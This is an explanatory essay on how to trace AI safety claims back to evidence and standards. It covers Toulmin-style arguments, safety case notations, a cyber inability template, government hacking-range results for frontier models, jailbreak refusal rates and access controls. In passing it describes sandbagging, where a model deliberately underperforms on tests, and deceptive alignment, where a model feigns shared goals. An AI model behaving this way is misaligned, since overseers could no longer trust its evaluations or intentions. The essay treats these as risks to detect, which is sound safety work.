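# Tracing AI Safety Claims to Their Evidence and Standards

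## What it takes to trace a safety claim

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system, or the way people develop or use it, is safe enough in some stated respect. AI developers make many of these claims in a system card, the document they publish with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Customers, regulators and outside researchers often have to rely on such claims because they cannot repeat the developer's tests. Tracing a claim means following it back, step by step, to the evidence or standard behind it. Tracing often fails at an early step. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 public claims by 12 model developers and found that only 21% could be directly verified from the material released with them.

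Suppose a company releases a model with this (invented) sentence:

> The model is below our high-risk threshold for cyber attacks, and our programme aligns with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework.

The framework is a guide to managing AI risks from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The sentence makes two claims that need different support. Only evidence about the model can show whether it is below the threshold. Checking whether the programme aligns with the framework means comparing what the company's staff do with what the framework says. Either claim could be true while the other is false, since a careless company may happen to release a weak model and diligence doesn't guarantee that a company will recognise a dangerous one.

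Writers on auditing make a similar distinction. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) separates model-level risks, such as dangerous capabilities, from governance-level risks, such as weak board oversight or release decisions, with security and monitoring in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI auditing as both verifying developers' claims and evaluating their systems and practices against standards.

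### Following the cyber claim back

Developers set their own capability thresholds. METR (2025), an independent evaluator that has compared developers' safety policies, describes a capability threshold as the point at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. It adds that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

The first link runs from the release statement to the company's own safety policy, which should define "high-risk". The definition might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. The next link runs from the policy to a test report, which might show that engineers gave the model 20 attempts at a simulated network and it failed every time. The last link runs from the report to the logs of those attempts. Both the report and the logs are evidence, meaning records that people can inspect and that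 someone offers in support of a claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a taxonomy of safety arguments, also counts user studies, benchmark comparisons and explanations of the mechanisms inside a model as evidence.

A company builds this chain in the opposite direction, starting with a concern about a capability. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes the stages in between. The company sets thresholds, tests the model, designs safeguards, reviews the results internally and then chooses what to disclose in the system card. The public sees only the last stage. A companion article, *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026), lists six items the public would need to trace a claim back: the claim's subject, its scope, the threat model (who might do harm, and how), the threshold, the evidence, and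 the decision that follows. The invented statement names a subject without a version number, mentions a threshold without defining it, and gives only two words of the threat model. It omits the scope, the evidence and the decision.

### Following the NIST claim back

The other half of the sentence leads to a public document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It is a standard in the broad sense of a published account of how people should do or measure something, against which others can compare a practice. Many standards consist of requirements. An organisation can claim conformity with such a standard, meaning that it meets the requirements, based on its own judgement or that of an outside assessor, who may issue a certificate.

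NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and applies to any sector and any use, and NIST expects organisations to put it into practice "in varying degrees". It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Ankura, in *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories beneath them. The actions within them "do not constitute a checklist", according to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). A company can write that it "aligns with" the framework whether it has acted on nine subcategories or all 72, and a reader cannot tell which from the claim alone.

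The invented statement also omits the version. NIST is revising version 1.0, after the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A company could align with the 2023 text but not the revised version, without changing anything it does. The title may change too. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that a White House order of September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence.

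From the framework, the next link runs to what the company's staff do, and it may pass through controls. A control is a safeguard or procedure from a published catalogue, such as limiting user privileges. An auditor can check whether a company limits user privileges more easily than whether it "governs" risk. To connect the two, someone draws up a mapping, a table that relates items in one framework to items in another. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) does this for NIST's framework row by row. One row relates the item Govern 1.0 to a control numbered GOV-02 and labels the relation "intersects with"; another relates the same item to control AAT-01 and labels it "subset of". (NIST's "map" function has nothing to do with such tables. It is about describing the setting in which a system will operate.)

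### What joins evidence to a claim

A chain of documents shows a reader where to look, but not why the record at the end should be persuasive. The usual vocabulary for explaining that comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he divided an argument into six parts, where formal logic had two, premises and conclusion. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, goes through Toulmin's best-known example. Someone claims that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. A listener can accept that Harry was born there and still ask how this supports the claim. The answer, that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, is called the warrant. The table sets the six parts beside the cyber claim.

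| Part | Harry | The cyber claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | The model is below the high-risk threshold |
| Data, or evidence | Bermuda is his birthplace | The model failed all 20 attempts on the simulated network |
| Warrant | Natives of Bermuda are generally British subjects | A model that fails on this simulated network will generally fail on well-defended real ones |
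| Backing for the warrant | Statutes on nationality in British colonies | Studies comparing results on simulated and real networks |
| Qualifier | "Presumably" | "Presumably", or a stated level of confidence |
| Rebuttal | His parents were aliens, or he became an American | The engineers did not draw out the model's full ability |

A warrant is the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim. Toulmin called warrants "inference-licences" and distinguished them from further items of information, but *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) argues that people who adopted his scheme have often distorted the idea. If the simulated network is a poor likeness of real ones, another 200 failed attempts on it add data but don't strengthen the warrant. Separating warrants from evidence also lets people disagree more precisely. *GroundWork* (2026), which applies the scheme to reasoning with language models, points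 out that a person can accept the evidence but question the warrant, or narrow the claim with a qualifier, without rejecting the whole argument.

In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues ask AI developers for a similar minimum. They want a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. They recommend presenting these in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have several notations for writing safety cases.

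Toulmin also thought that different fields accept different kinds of backing. A system of biological classification backs the warrant that a whale will be a mammal, statutes back the one about Bermudans, and statistics back the one that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. The two claims in the release statement also need different kinds of backing. The cyber claim needs measurements to back its warrant. The NIST claim needs something more like a statute, namely an agreed rule for how much of the framework a company must follow before it may say that it aligns, and NIST supplies no such rule. A reader who also infers from the company's alignment that its models are safe needs statistics on whether companies that follow the framework release safer models.

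### Links that run both ways

Software engineers have worked on the links for decades. In 1994 Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein defined requirements traceability as the ability to follow a requirement through its whole life, forwards and backwards, and surveys such as *Feature Request Analysis and Processing* (2025) still quote their definition. A requirement states what a system must do, for instance that a login page must lock an account after five wrong passwords. An engineer can trace this requirement forwards to a design, then to the code that implements it, then to a test that enters five wrong passwords. To trace backwards, the engineer starts from the test, or from a puzzling line of code, and looks for the requirement it serves and the person who asked for that requirement.

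Forward links reveal requirements that nobody has built or tested, and backward links reveal work that nobody asked for. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on these links, says the reason to tie each design decision to a requirement is to avoid over-engineering.

Links can also lead to documents about a system without reaching the system itself. *Feature Request Analysis and Processing* describes a study of Android developers which found that users' requests were strongly associated with release notes, and notably less so with changes to the source code.

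The familiar way to trace a safety claim is backward, from the published sentence to the log file. Tracing forward gets less attention but may matter as much. If engineers discover a fault in the simulated network, they can use forward links to find the published statements they now have to correct. Forward links also expose omissions. Working backward from a release statement leads only to the tests that the company chose to cite. If the company ran another cyber test, got an alarming result and built no claim on it, only someone who starts from the full list of tests will find it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) counts the traceability of requirements and responsibilities among the lessons of past disasters that AI developers have yet to learn.

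A traceability link records only that two things belong together, as the lockout test belongs to the lockout requirement. It doesn't show whether the test is any good. To judge that, engineers and readers of system cards both need a warrant.

### Four questions to ask of any link

Toulmin's scheme and the engineers' practice together suggest four questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it contain what the author of the claim attributes to it?
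3. Does it cover this system and this use?
4. How strongly does it support the claim?

A patient reader with access to the documents can usually settle the first two by reading them. The last two depend on the warrant, and even specialists lack settled methods for assessing it. The open problems that Buhl and colleagues list for the field include how far arguments and evaluations generalise and how to quantify confidence in an argument. Samadi scores a document's quality separately from confidence in the evidence, since a well-organised document may rest on evidence that no outsider can see.

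The same four questions apply to the cyber claim. The test report exists and records 20 attempts with no successes. But the engineers ran the test seven weeks before release, on an unfinished version of the model with no internet access, and the company now sells the finished model as an agent that works for hours with a browser and a command line. The framework's opening chapter, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), warns about both gaps: measurements early in a system's life may differ from later ones, and laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in operation. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar problem in aviation. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for its use in the 737 MAX-8. But the system had key differences in the new aircraft, pilots did not know about them, and fatal accidents followed.

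The evidence is also too weak to support the claim, even for the version that the engineers tested. If the model's true chance of breaking in on any one attempt is *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. This stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%. So the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a model that breaks in about one time in seven. An attacker who made 30 attempts with that model would have a 1 − 0.86^30, or about 99%, chance of succeeding at least once.

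The same questions apply to the NIST claim. The framework exists, and the company could publish a table that sets its procedures beside 31 of the 72 subcategories and quotes each one accurately. But the table might describe the team that handles consumer products, when a different team tested and released this model. As for strength, NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and where no guidelines exist it leaves each organisation to define a reasonable tolerance. A company could therefore accept a great deal of cyber risk, document the decision carefully and still say that it aligns. Because the two claims share a sentence, a reader may also think that NIST's framework endorses the company's threshold. The framework contains no cyber threshold, so if the company meant this, the claim would fail at the second question.

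An overclaim is a claim wider or stronger than its evidence or cited standard supports. A claim that fails the third question is too wide, and one that fails the fourth is too strong. More precise wording can be enough to fix an overclaim: "An unfinished version of the model, without internet access, failed in 20 attempts to break into our simulated network, and our consumer products team has written procedures for 31 of the 72 subcategories of AI RMF 1.0." All four questions now have good answers.

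### Four views on where the support should come from

People who want better-supported safety claims disagree about what developers should produce. Some want developers to write out the whole argument from evidence to claim, so that critics can challenge each step. Others want developers to follow shared standards, so that outsiders can judge every company by the same criteria. Advocates of mapping want companies to reuse their work under one framework by showing in a table how far it meets the requirements of another. Still others distrust documents of every kind and would rather inspect the system itself.

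## The case for a written argument from evidence to claim

Standards for critical systems usually list the evidence that engineers must produce. DO-178C, the guidance for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, and a manufacturer that meets them ends up with a large body of test results and review records. DO-178C doesn't explain why those records are enough. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, considers that explanation the chief thing an assurance case adds. (An assurance case is a safety case widened to cover properties other than safety.)

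A list of objectives with no stated rationale works well while new systems resemble old ones. Rushby reports that, as of 2015, investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty software requirements. But that record covers only the kinds of system engineers had already built. DO-178C lets manufacturers use an alternative method if they can show that it will satisfy the objectives, which is hard when nobody has written down how the objectives together make a system safe.

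Rushby tries to reconstruct the purpose of the part of DO-178C that covers reviewing the "high-level requirements" for a piece of software. The underlying claim seems to be that these correctly represent the requirements for the whole system. Some objectives support this claim directly, by checking that the software requirements leave nothing out and add nothing. Rushby suggests that some of the five remaining objectives, such as making each requirement verifiable, raise confidence that people can do the main checks properly. A manufacturer that wanted to drop one of the five could use this reconstruction to work out what it would lose.

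*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), written by safety engineers at the University of York, makes the same case from the history of regulation. It reports that Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, followed by offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Regulators stopped prescribing methods and instead set goals, which operators had to argue they had met. The thinking was that the people who build a system are best placed to decide how to make it safe, and that prescriptive rules lag behind a fast-changing industry.

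The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) promotes safety cases for a more practical reason. A developer's safety policy covers all its models, so someone still has to show that a particular model meets it. Buhl and colleagues imagine a writer sending the case to a red team, which either returns it with objections or passes it to whoever decides on release. Later, if a way round the model's safeguards appears on social media, the response team can check whether the case already allowed for it.

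Habli and colleagues concede that critics have found no robust evidence that safety cases work as regulation, and that industries adopt them because the idea is plausible. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. So the rationale for AI safety cases is good, but they do not yet have a track record comparable to that of DO-178C.

### Two notations

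Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram. The two common notations are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that about three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN by 2014.

CAE stands for claims, arguments and evidence. An argument here is the reasoning that gets from evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim, so it contains the warrant. AI safety cases mostly use two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For example, an aircraft component is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, such as when a model's failure on a set of hacking exercises is used to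 argue that it is bad at hacking. Decomposition needs a side-claim that the parts cover the whole, and substitution needs one that the two things are alike.

The table applies GSN's six elements to the invented claim from the previous section, in which a model failed 20 times to break into a simulated network.

| GSN element | What it holds | In the cyber claim | Nearest place in CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
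| Goal | A statement that needs support | The model is below the high-risk threshold | Claim |
| Strategy | The way a goal breaks into smaller goals | Consider each type of attacker in turn | Argument |
| Solution | A pointer to a record | Logs of the 20 attempts | Evidence |
| Context | Definitions and scope | The company's definition of "high-risk"; the version and tools tested | Wording of the claim |
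| Assumption | A statement the author relies on without supporting it | The engineers drew out the model's full ability | Side-claim |
| Justification | The reason for choosing a goal or strategy | Why these types of attacker are the ones that matter | Text of the argument |

In GSN diagrams, one kind of arrow joins a goal to whatever supports it, and another attaches context, assumptions and justifications. Rushby finds CAE and GSN diagrams much alike apart from their shapes and the direction of their arrows. CAE puts more emphasis on justifying each step, sometimes at length, while GSN puts more on overall structure. GSN also has patterns, which are reusable templates for whole arguments and come with critical questions for anyone who adopts them. In the York patterns, curly brackets mark a term the user must fill in, and a black square on a link points to a separate argument about how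 much confidence the link deserves.

Both notations are vague about context and assumptions. If an aircraft had a fourth mode, such as being under tow, all three sub-claims above could be true and the top claim still false. Other assumptions determine whether a statement has any meaning. Rushby's example is *x*/*y* > 3, which makes no sense unless *y* differs from zero. Similarly, "The model scored below the threshold" has no clear meaning until the context specifies which threshold and which version. Rushby proposes reading each sub-claim assuming that the ones before it in the same step are true, which makes the order explicit and prevents circular reasoning. He also warns that large cases need many authors. One team may define a claim and another rely on it while understanding its terms differently, and no tool checks for this.

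### Defeaters and the indefeasible argument

Few steps in a safety case are proofs, so a claim can be false even when the evidence for it is strong. A reviewer's main job is therefore to look for defeaters, the reasons for doubt that Toulmin called rebuttals. A defeater may count against the claim, the evidence or the link between them. If outside testers get the model into the simulated network, that is a reason to reject the claim. If the logs show that the network was offline during seven of the 20 attempts, the evidence is weaker than it seemed. If the simulated network doesn't resemble real ones closely enough, the link between the evidence and the claim fails.

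Safety case authors can add defeaters, or reasons for doubt, to the diagram beside the parts of the argument they challenge. They then need to address each defeater by adding evidence to resolve it, narrowing the claim, or leaving the doubt visible to the person who decides on release.

Rushby's test for when reviewers can stop searching, developed with the assurance researcher Robin Bloomfield, is that the finished argument should be indefeasible. The idea comes from the theory of knowledge. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a true belief and a good reason for it, but we hesitate to call it knowledge. One explanation is that learning the clock had stopped would destroy their reason. A safety case passes the test if reviewers have searched so thoroughly that no credible new information would change their decision. Convincing every reviewer is not enough to pass.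 Some doubts may remain, provided that reviewers know about them and judge them too small to matter.

Rushby thinks it unfortunate that Toulmin's scheme had so much influence on safety cases. Toulmin wanted to handle fields such as ethics, where people may not agree on their premises, and in Rushby's view he gave up logic's main strength, the ability to check reasoning separately from subject matter. Whatever one thinks of Toulmin, it is useful for a reviewer of a decomposition to ask first whether the sub-claims would establish the top claim if they were all true, and then whether each one is true. But logic can't settle much of the disagreement about frontier AI, because it is about premises, including what counts as an acceptable risk.

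The test also depends on people's ability to imagine what could go wrong, and confirmation bias makes this harder. Reviewers of a new AI model have far less to draw on than aircraft engineers, who have decades of accident reports.

### The cyber inability template

The fullest example for frontier AI is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, November 2024), which uses CAE to set out how a developer might argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. This is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by some of the same researchers, had sketched an argument of this kind a month earlier but explicitly did not claim that it was sound. Developers were already relying on this reasoning, often without stating it.

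The top claim covers all of a model's risks and is outside the paper's scope. The paper divides it by type of risk and follows only one branch, the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it.

The template divides cyber risk into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel attacks. Together these cover all attacks by definition. Developers can test a model on conventional attacks, but they can't write tests for attacks nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the template therefore relies on evidence that the developer watches for them, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and can take the model offline in an emergency. The template also includes two defeaters: harm might spread faster than the developer can react, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product.

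**From conventional attacks to risk models.** A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the AI system can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years' professional experience. Developers need to check at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI system that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with advanced ones. One defeater is that governments keep some attack methods secret. The suggested response is to work with national cybersecurity authorities.

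**From a risk model to proxy tasks.** Developers will not test a model by having it attack a real power station, so the template substitutes capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests whether the model can find weaknesses, and another tests whether it can exploit them. For this to work, the exercises have to predict success in real attacks, and the pass mark has to separate an apprentice from a non-expert. To set the pass mark properly, evaluators have to measure how people at each level perform with only internet search. The defeaters are that evaluators have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on, and that separate scores may miss what a model can do by combining skills.

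**From proxy tasks to a test result.** The developer chooses whether to run the exercises with the model alone, with occasional human help, or with people using it as an assistant. The bottom claim is then that the model scored no higher than the apprentice's baseline in this set-up. A low score might only mean that the evaluators did a poor job, so the template adds a claim that they drew out the model's full ability. They should try the best available prompts and tools and fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of success) until more effort brings little improvement. They also have to rule out sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. A state with a private collection of software flaws might still fine-tune the model better than they did.

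The argument is easy to follow from the bottom up. The model scored badly on the exercises, so it can't do the tasks they represent, so it can't turn a data analyst into a competent hacker, so it poses no unacceptable risk from known kinds of attack. Somebody who disagrees can identify the exact step they reject. The template also assumes some side-claims without support, for instance that poor effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. And it treats every claim as simply true or false, although according to the paper, developers would hold them with varying confidence.

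### Which links break

This argument no longer works for the strongest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on two OpenAI models that attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is AISI's hardest test of hacking ability. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 runs that finished. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as an inability argument requires.

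The bottom claim fails first. In April 2026, before Zero Energy, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. The template sets a much lower threshold, an apprentice's score. Once a model passes that threshold, every claim above the bottom one loses its support.

A claim that loses its support may still be true. The network was simulated, it had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, which tests models by having them attack real software and hardware, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of Irregular's "Hard" challenges and none of its "Elite" ones. A developer could perhaps still argue that the model can't break into the best-defended systems. But that claim doesn't help in the template,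 where the argument starts from the easiest attacks. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model will fail hard ones, but failing the hardest test is little evidence about whether it can help a data analyst. For the same reason, the fact that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy does little to support this kind of argument about it.

The branch of the argument on novel attacks is also in doubt. In 2024 the authors could say that no language model release had led to a novel attack and that it was speculative whether one ever would. AISI's Zero Energy range has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. Finding an unplanned route isn't the same as inventing a new kind of attack, but it makes waiting for trouble before responding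 look like a much weaker plan.

Once the model has shown the ability in question, nobody needs to complete the part of the template that proves the evaluators tried hard enough and the model wasn't sandbagging.

OpenAI had begun to back away from the inability claim before these tests. Its "Critical" threshold covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out" that the model had reached that level, and it later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. AISI says its results support that rating for both models.

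### An argument from safeguards

A Critical rating doesn't prevent release, but OpenAI said it requires additional safeguards first, SecurityWeek reports. So the top claim has to change from "this model can't help attackers much" to "this model, with these safeguards, doesn't help attackers much". Goemans and colleagues mention this alternative but don't develop it. The York group's GSN pattern lets the developer argue, for each dangerous capability, either that the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome or that specific measures reduce the risk.

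One branch of the new argument would claim that the model refuses to help. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether that is high enough depends on what an attacker does next. If each attempt were independent, five attempts would produce at least one answer about 36% of the time with Astra and 93% with Sol. After 20 attempts, the figure for Astra would be 83%. But a single answer may not be much use, since the median break-in at Zero Energy took Astra 15.4 hours, and an attacker would have to keep the model cooperating throughout. The refusal rate doesn't show whether an attacker could do that, so the case needs tests in which skilled people try to complete a whole attack with the model.

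Other branches would cover what happens when a refusal fails. OpenAI sets stricter limits on accounts it considers higher risk, and its monitoring now covers more context for them. The case would have to show that this monitoring detects an attack in time to stop it, and that nobody can get the model without its safeguards by stealing it or misusing access inside the company. An inability argument didn't need the branch on theft and insider misuse, because stealing a model doesn't make it capable of harm. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download are in a worse position, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the model back.

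Evidence about a model's abilities and evidence about its safeguards also go out of date in different ways. The model tested is fixed, although better prompts or tools may reveal more of its ability. But people keep trying to get round safeguards, and someone may find a new jailbreak the day after the tests finish.

### Keeping a case current

Goemans and colleagues ask developers to attach a protocol for revising the safety case when circumstances change. In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues went further and proposed a "dynamic" safety case for frontier AI, which developers would revise with the help of software. They borrowed from work on self-driving cars, where engineers attach measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case and monitor those indicators after release. They demonstrated the idea on the cyber inability template.

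In an argument from safeguards, the developer might link the claim "the model refuses cyber attacks" to the refusal rate on a test set, with a minimum of, say, 90%. The software would rerun the test whenever the model or its safeguards changed. If the rate dropped to 86%, the software would flag that claim and every claim that depends on it, and somebody would have to repair the argument or reconsider the release. If the engineers replaced the model, the software would mark every piece of evidence that came from the old version. This is the forward tracing described in the previous section, and it works only if the developer has recorded the links.

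A small change in version number can greatly weaken a safety argument. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve Zero Energy, so a developer might have argued that the cost would deter casual attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra cut both the time and the cost by more than half. AISI also tested a pre-release version, so a developer citing the results in a safety case would need to explain why they apply to the model that customers use.

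Indicators detect only the changes that somebody thought to measure. In April, Claude Mythos Preview solved AISI's earlier simulated network in three of ten attempts. An indicator tied to that network would have shown later models scoring higher, but not whether they could break into a network with much stronger defences and no planted route. AISI found that out by building such a network. A dynamic safety case can automate the bookkeeping, but people still have to look for new defeaters, and at this rate of progress they may have only a few months to do it.

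### Safety engineers against the alignment community

The researchers who brought safety cases to frontier AI mostly came from the alignment community, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Feakins and colleagues, writing from York, argue that this community adopted the name but omitted much of the method. Its papers justify safety cases by citing their use in aviation and nuclear power, but that justification fails unless the community also adopts the techniques those industries use.

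Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize the timing of alignment safety cases. In safety engineering, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Alignment safety cases are mostly used to argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

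They also find a fault in the cyber template. The claim about novel attacks rests directly on its three pieces of evidence, with no argument in between. The missing step is important because the claim depends on monitoring, revising the case and switching off the model together being fast enough to prevent serious harm, and the template's own defeater is that they may not be.

Feakins and colleagues want developers to list hazards, remove the ones they can, and reduce the rest until the burden of reducing them further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A named person would then accept the remaining risk. The hazard that a model will help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons begins with dangerous material in the training data, which is too large for developers to remove all such material. Training on human feedback reduces the risk but sometimes fails,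 so developers add further safety training. Human feedback may also make the model more prone to flattery, and somebody has to decide whether to accept that.

Their case study turns this into a GSN diagram. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events. One is help with such weapons, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. For each event, the diagram sets separate goals for the developer's work during development, at deployment and afterwards, and evidence supports each goal. A reader can therefore see whether a developer has put all its effort into the final tests.

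The case study works better as a layout for a safety case than as a safety case itself. Its evidence comes from published research on topics such as filtering training data and blocking jailbreaks, not from the records of any one model. Its top goal is also absolute, although the paper states that some risk always remains and that the question is how much to accept. Alignment researchers could also reply that they never meant safety cases to stop at release. Goemans and colleagues present their template as a proof of concept and expect later safety cases to inform decisions about training, and Buhl and colleagues describe a case that evolves throughout development.

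The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which shares an author with the critique, is more conciliatory. It joins four modules: the ethics of using a system, the safety of the whole system, the safety of models built for one purpose, and the safety of general-purpose models. The structure of the last module comes from the alignment literature. Habli and colleagues hold that safety depends on context, so a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. But they accept that some behaviours, such as undermining human oversight, are worrying in any context, and that developers should rule them out with high confidence before they know where the model will be used.

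One of their examples shows what designing for safety can achieve. Engineers had trained an AI system to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, where a sudden change of dose can do serious harm. Clinicians made large dose changes in 3% of cases, but the system recommended them in 35%. The engineers then altered the training to penalise changes above a set size and gave the system information about relative dose changes, and the rate fell to 8%. A reader can trace the argument from a danger to the patient, through a requirement, to a term in the training formula.

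It's hard to see how to do the same for hacking. No simple quantity measures whether a piece of code will help someone attack a power station, and much of the skill involved is ordinary programming skill that customers pay for. Habli and colleagues say that designing for safety may be among the hardest goals with frontier models, and suggest concentrating on the systems people build around the models. The alignment researchers' focus on capabilities looks reasonable here, since developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it.

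The engineers have the stronger argument about how much organisations matter to safety. AISI researchers implied in 2025 that arguments from a company's culture and training matter only for less capable systems, but Feakins and colleagues suggest that the opposite may be true. Who runs a model matters little when the model is too weak to do harm. The safety of a more capable model like GPT-6.2 Astra depends partly on who reviews suspicious accounts, how quickly they act, and who inside the company can switch off the safeguards.

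## The case for conformity with shared standards

A developer that writes its own safety case also designs much of its own test. In the cyber template, for instance, the developer picks the attackers, the exercises and the pass mark. Reviewers can object to any of these choices, but another developer will choose differently, so a customer comparing the safety of two models has to read two long arguments with no common measure.

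Shared standards take many of those choices away from the developer. People from many organisations agree on the requirements in advance, and every developer works to the same list. Readers can then trace a safety claim to a document the developer did not write. A company can't quietly give itself an easier test, and if two companies report against the same requirement, outsiders can compare the two companies.

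Standards also hold more experience than any one company has. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6* links a single control, on limiting access, to the known attack techniques it protects against, such as extracting passwords from a computer's memory. A young AI company that adopts the control gets some protection against attacks it has never seen. The experience can come from people whom developers might not think to consult. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer organisation ANEC worked on Europe's first standard for its AI law from the beginning. (CEN and CENELEC are the two European standards bodies that wrote it.)

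Shared standards also make safety claims cheaper to check. Few customers employ anyone who can judge a bespoke safety argument. If 300 customers each spent two days on a developer's safety case, they would spend 600 working days in total and might reach 300 different conclusions. A single audit against a standard costs less, and all 300 can use the result. Standards also save small developers money, because they don't have to work out from first principles what a regulator will accept.

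The good record of airliner software under DO-178C suggests how well conformity with a shared standard can work. An assessor can check whether a manufacturer has met a DO-178C objective, but the standards that AI developers cite vary greatly in how much an assessor can check.

### One control, from catalogue to audit

The most specific of these standards are control catalogues. US federal agencies use NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53. It sorts controls into families, such as access control, whose control numbers begin with AC. AC-2 covers account management, and AC-6 covers least privilege, the principle that people get only the access their work requires. Many controls have numbered enhancements that add stricter or more specific requirements. NIST wrote the catalogue for information systems in general and has since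 worked on overlays that adapt it to AI.

Take AC-6(7), the enhancement on reviewing users' privileges. It bears on the branch of a safeguards argument that covers theft and insider misuse.

To select controls, an organisation first rates the damage that a breach of a given system would do as low, moderate or high. Each rating has a baseline, which is a starting set of controls. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue, marks AC-6 for the moderate and high baselines. If an AI developer gives a high rating to the system that stores its model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model, then AC-6 applies and the developer selects AC-6(7) with it.

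The control, as set out in Cloudaware's *AC-6(7) Least Privilege*, requires the organisation to review certain users' privileges at a set frequency to confirm that they still need them, and to remove or reassign privileges where necessary. The catalogue leaves the users and the frequency blank, so the developer has to fill them in to implement the control. This developer writes in "everyone who can copy the weights or switch off the safeguards" and "every 90 days". Four times a year, a manager reviews a list of 40 accounts and removes access that people no longer need.

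The blanks let both a tax office and an AI company use the catalogue, but they also bring back some of the old problem. Another developer could write in "summer interns" and "every five years" and truthfully say that it has implemented AC-6(7). A powerful customer can prevent this by limiting what goes in the blanks. In a worksheet that AT&T (2018) prepared as a contractor, the blank for how often to review accounts under AC-2 has a minimum of once a year. The US Department of Education's *Access Control Standard* (2023) makes the catalogue's access controls binding on the department's contractors and outside service providers as well as its staff.

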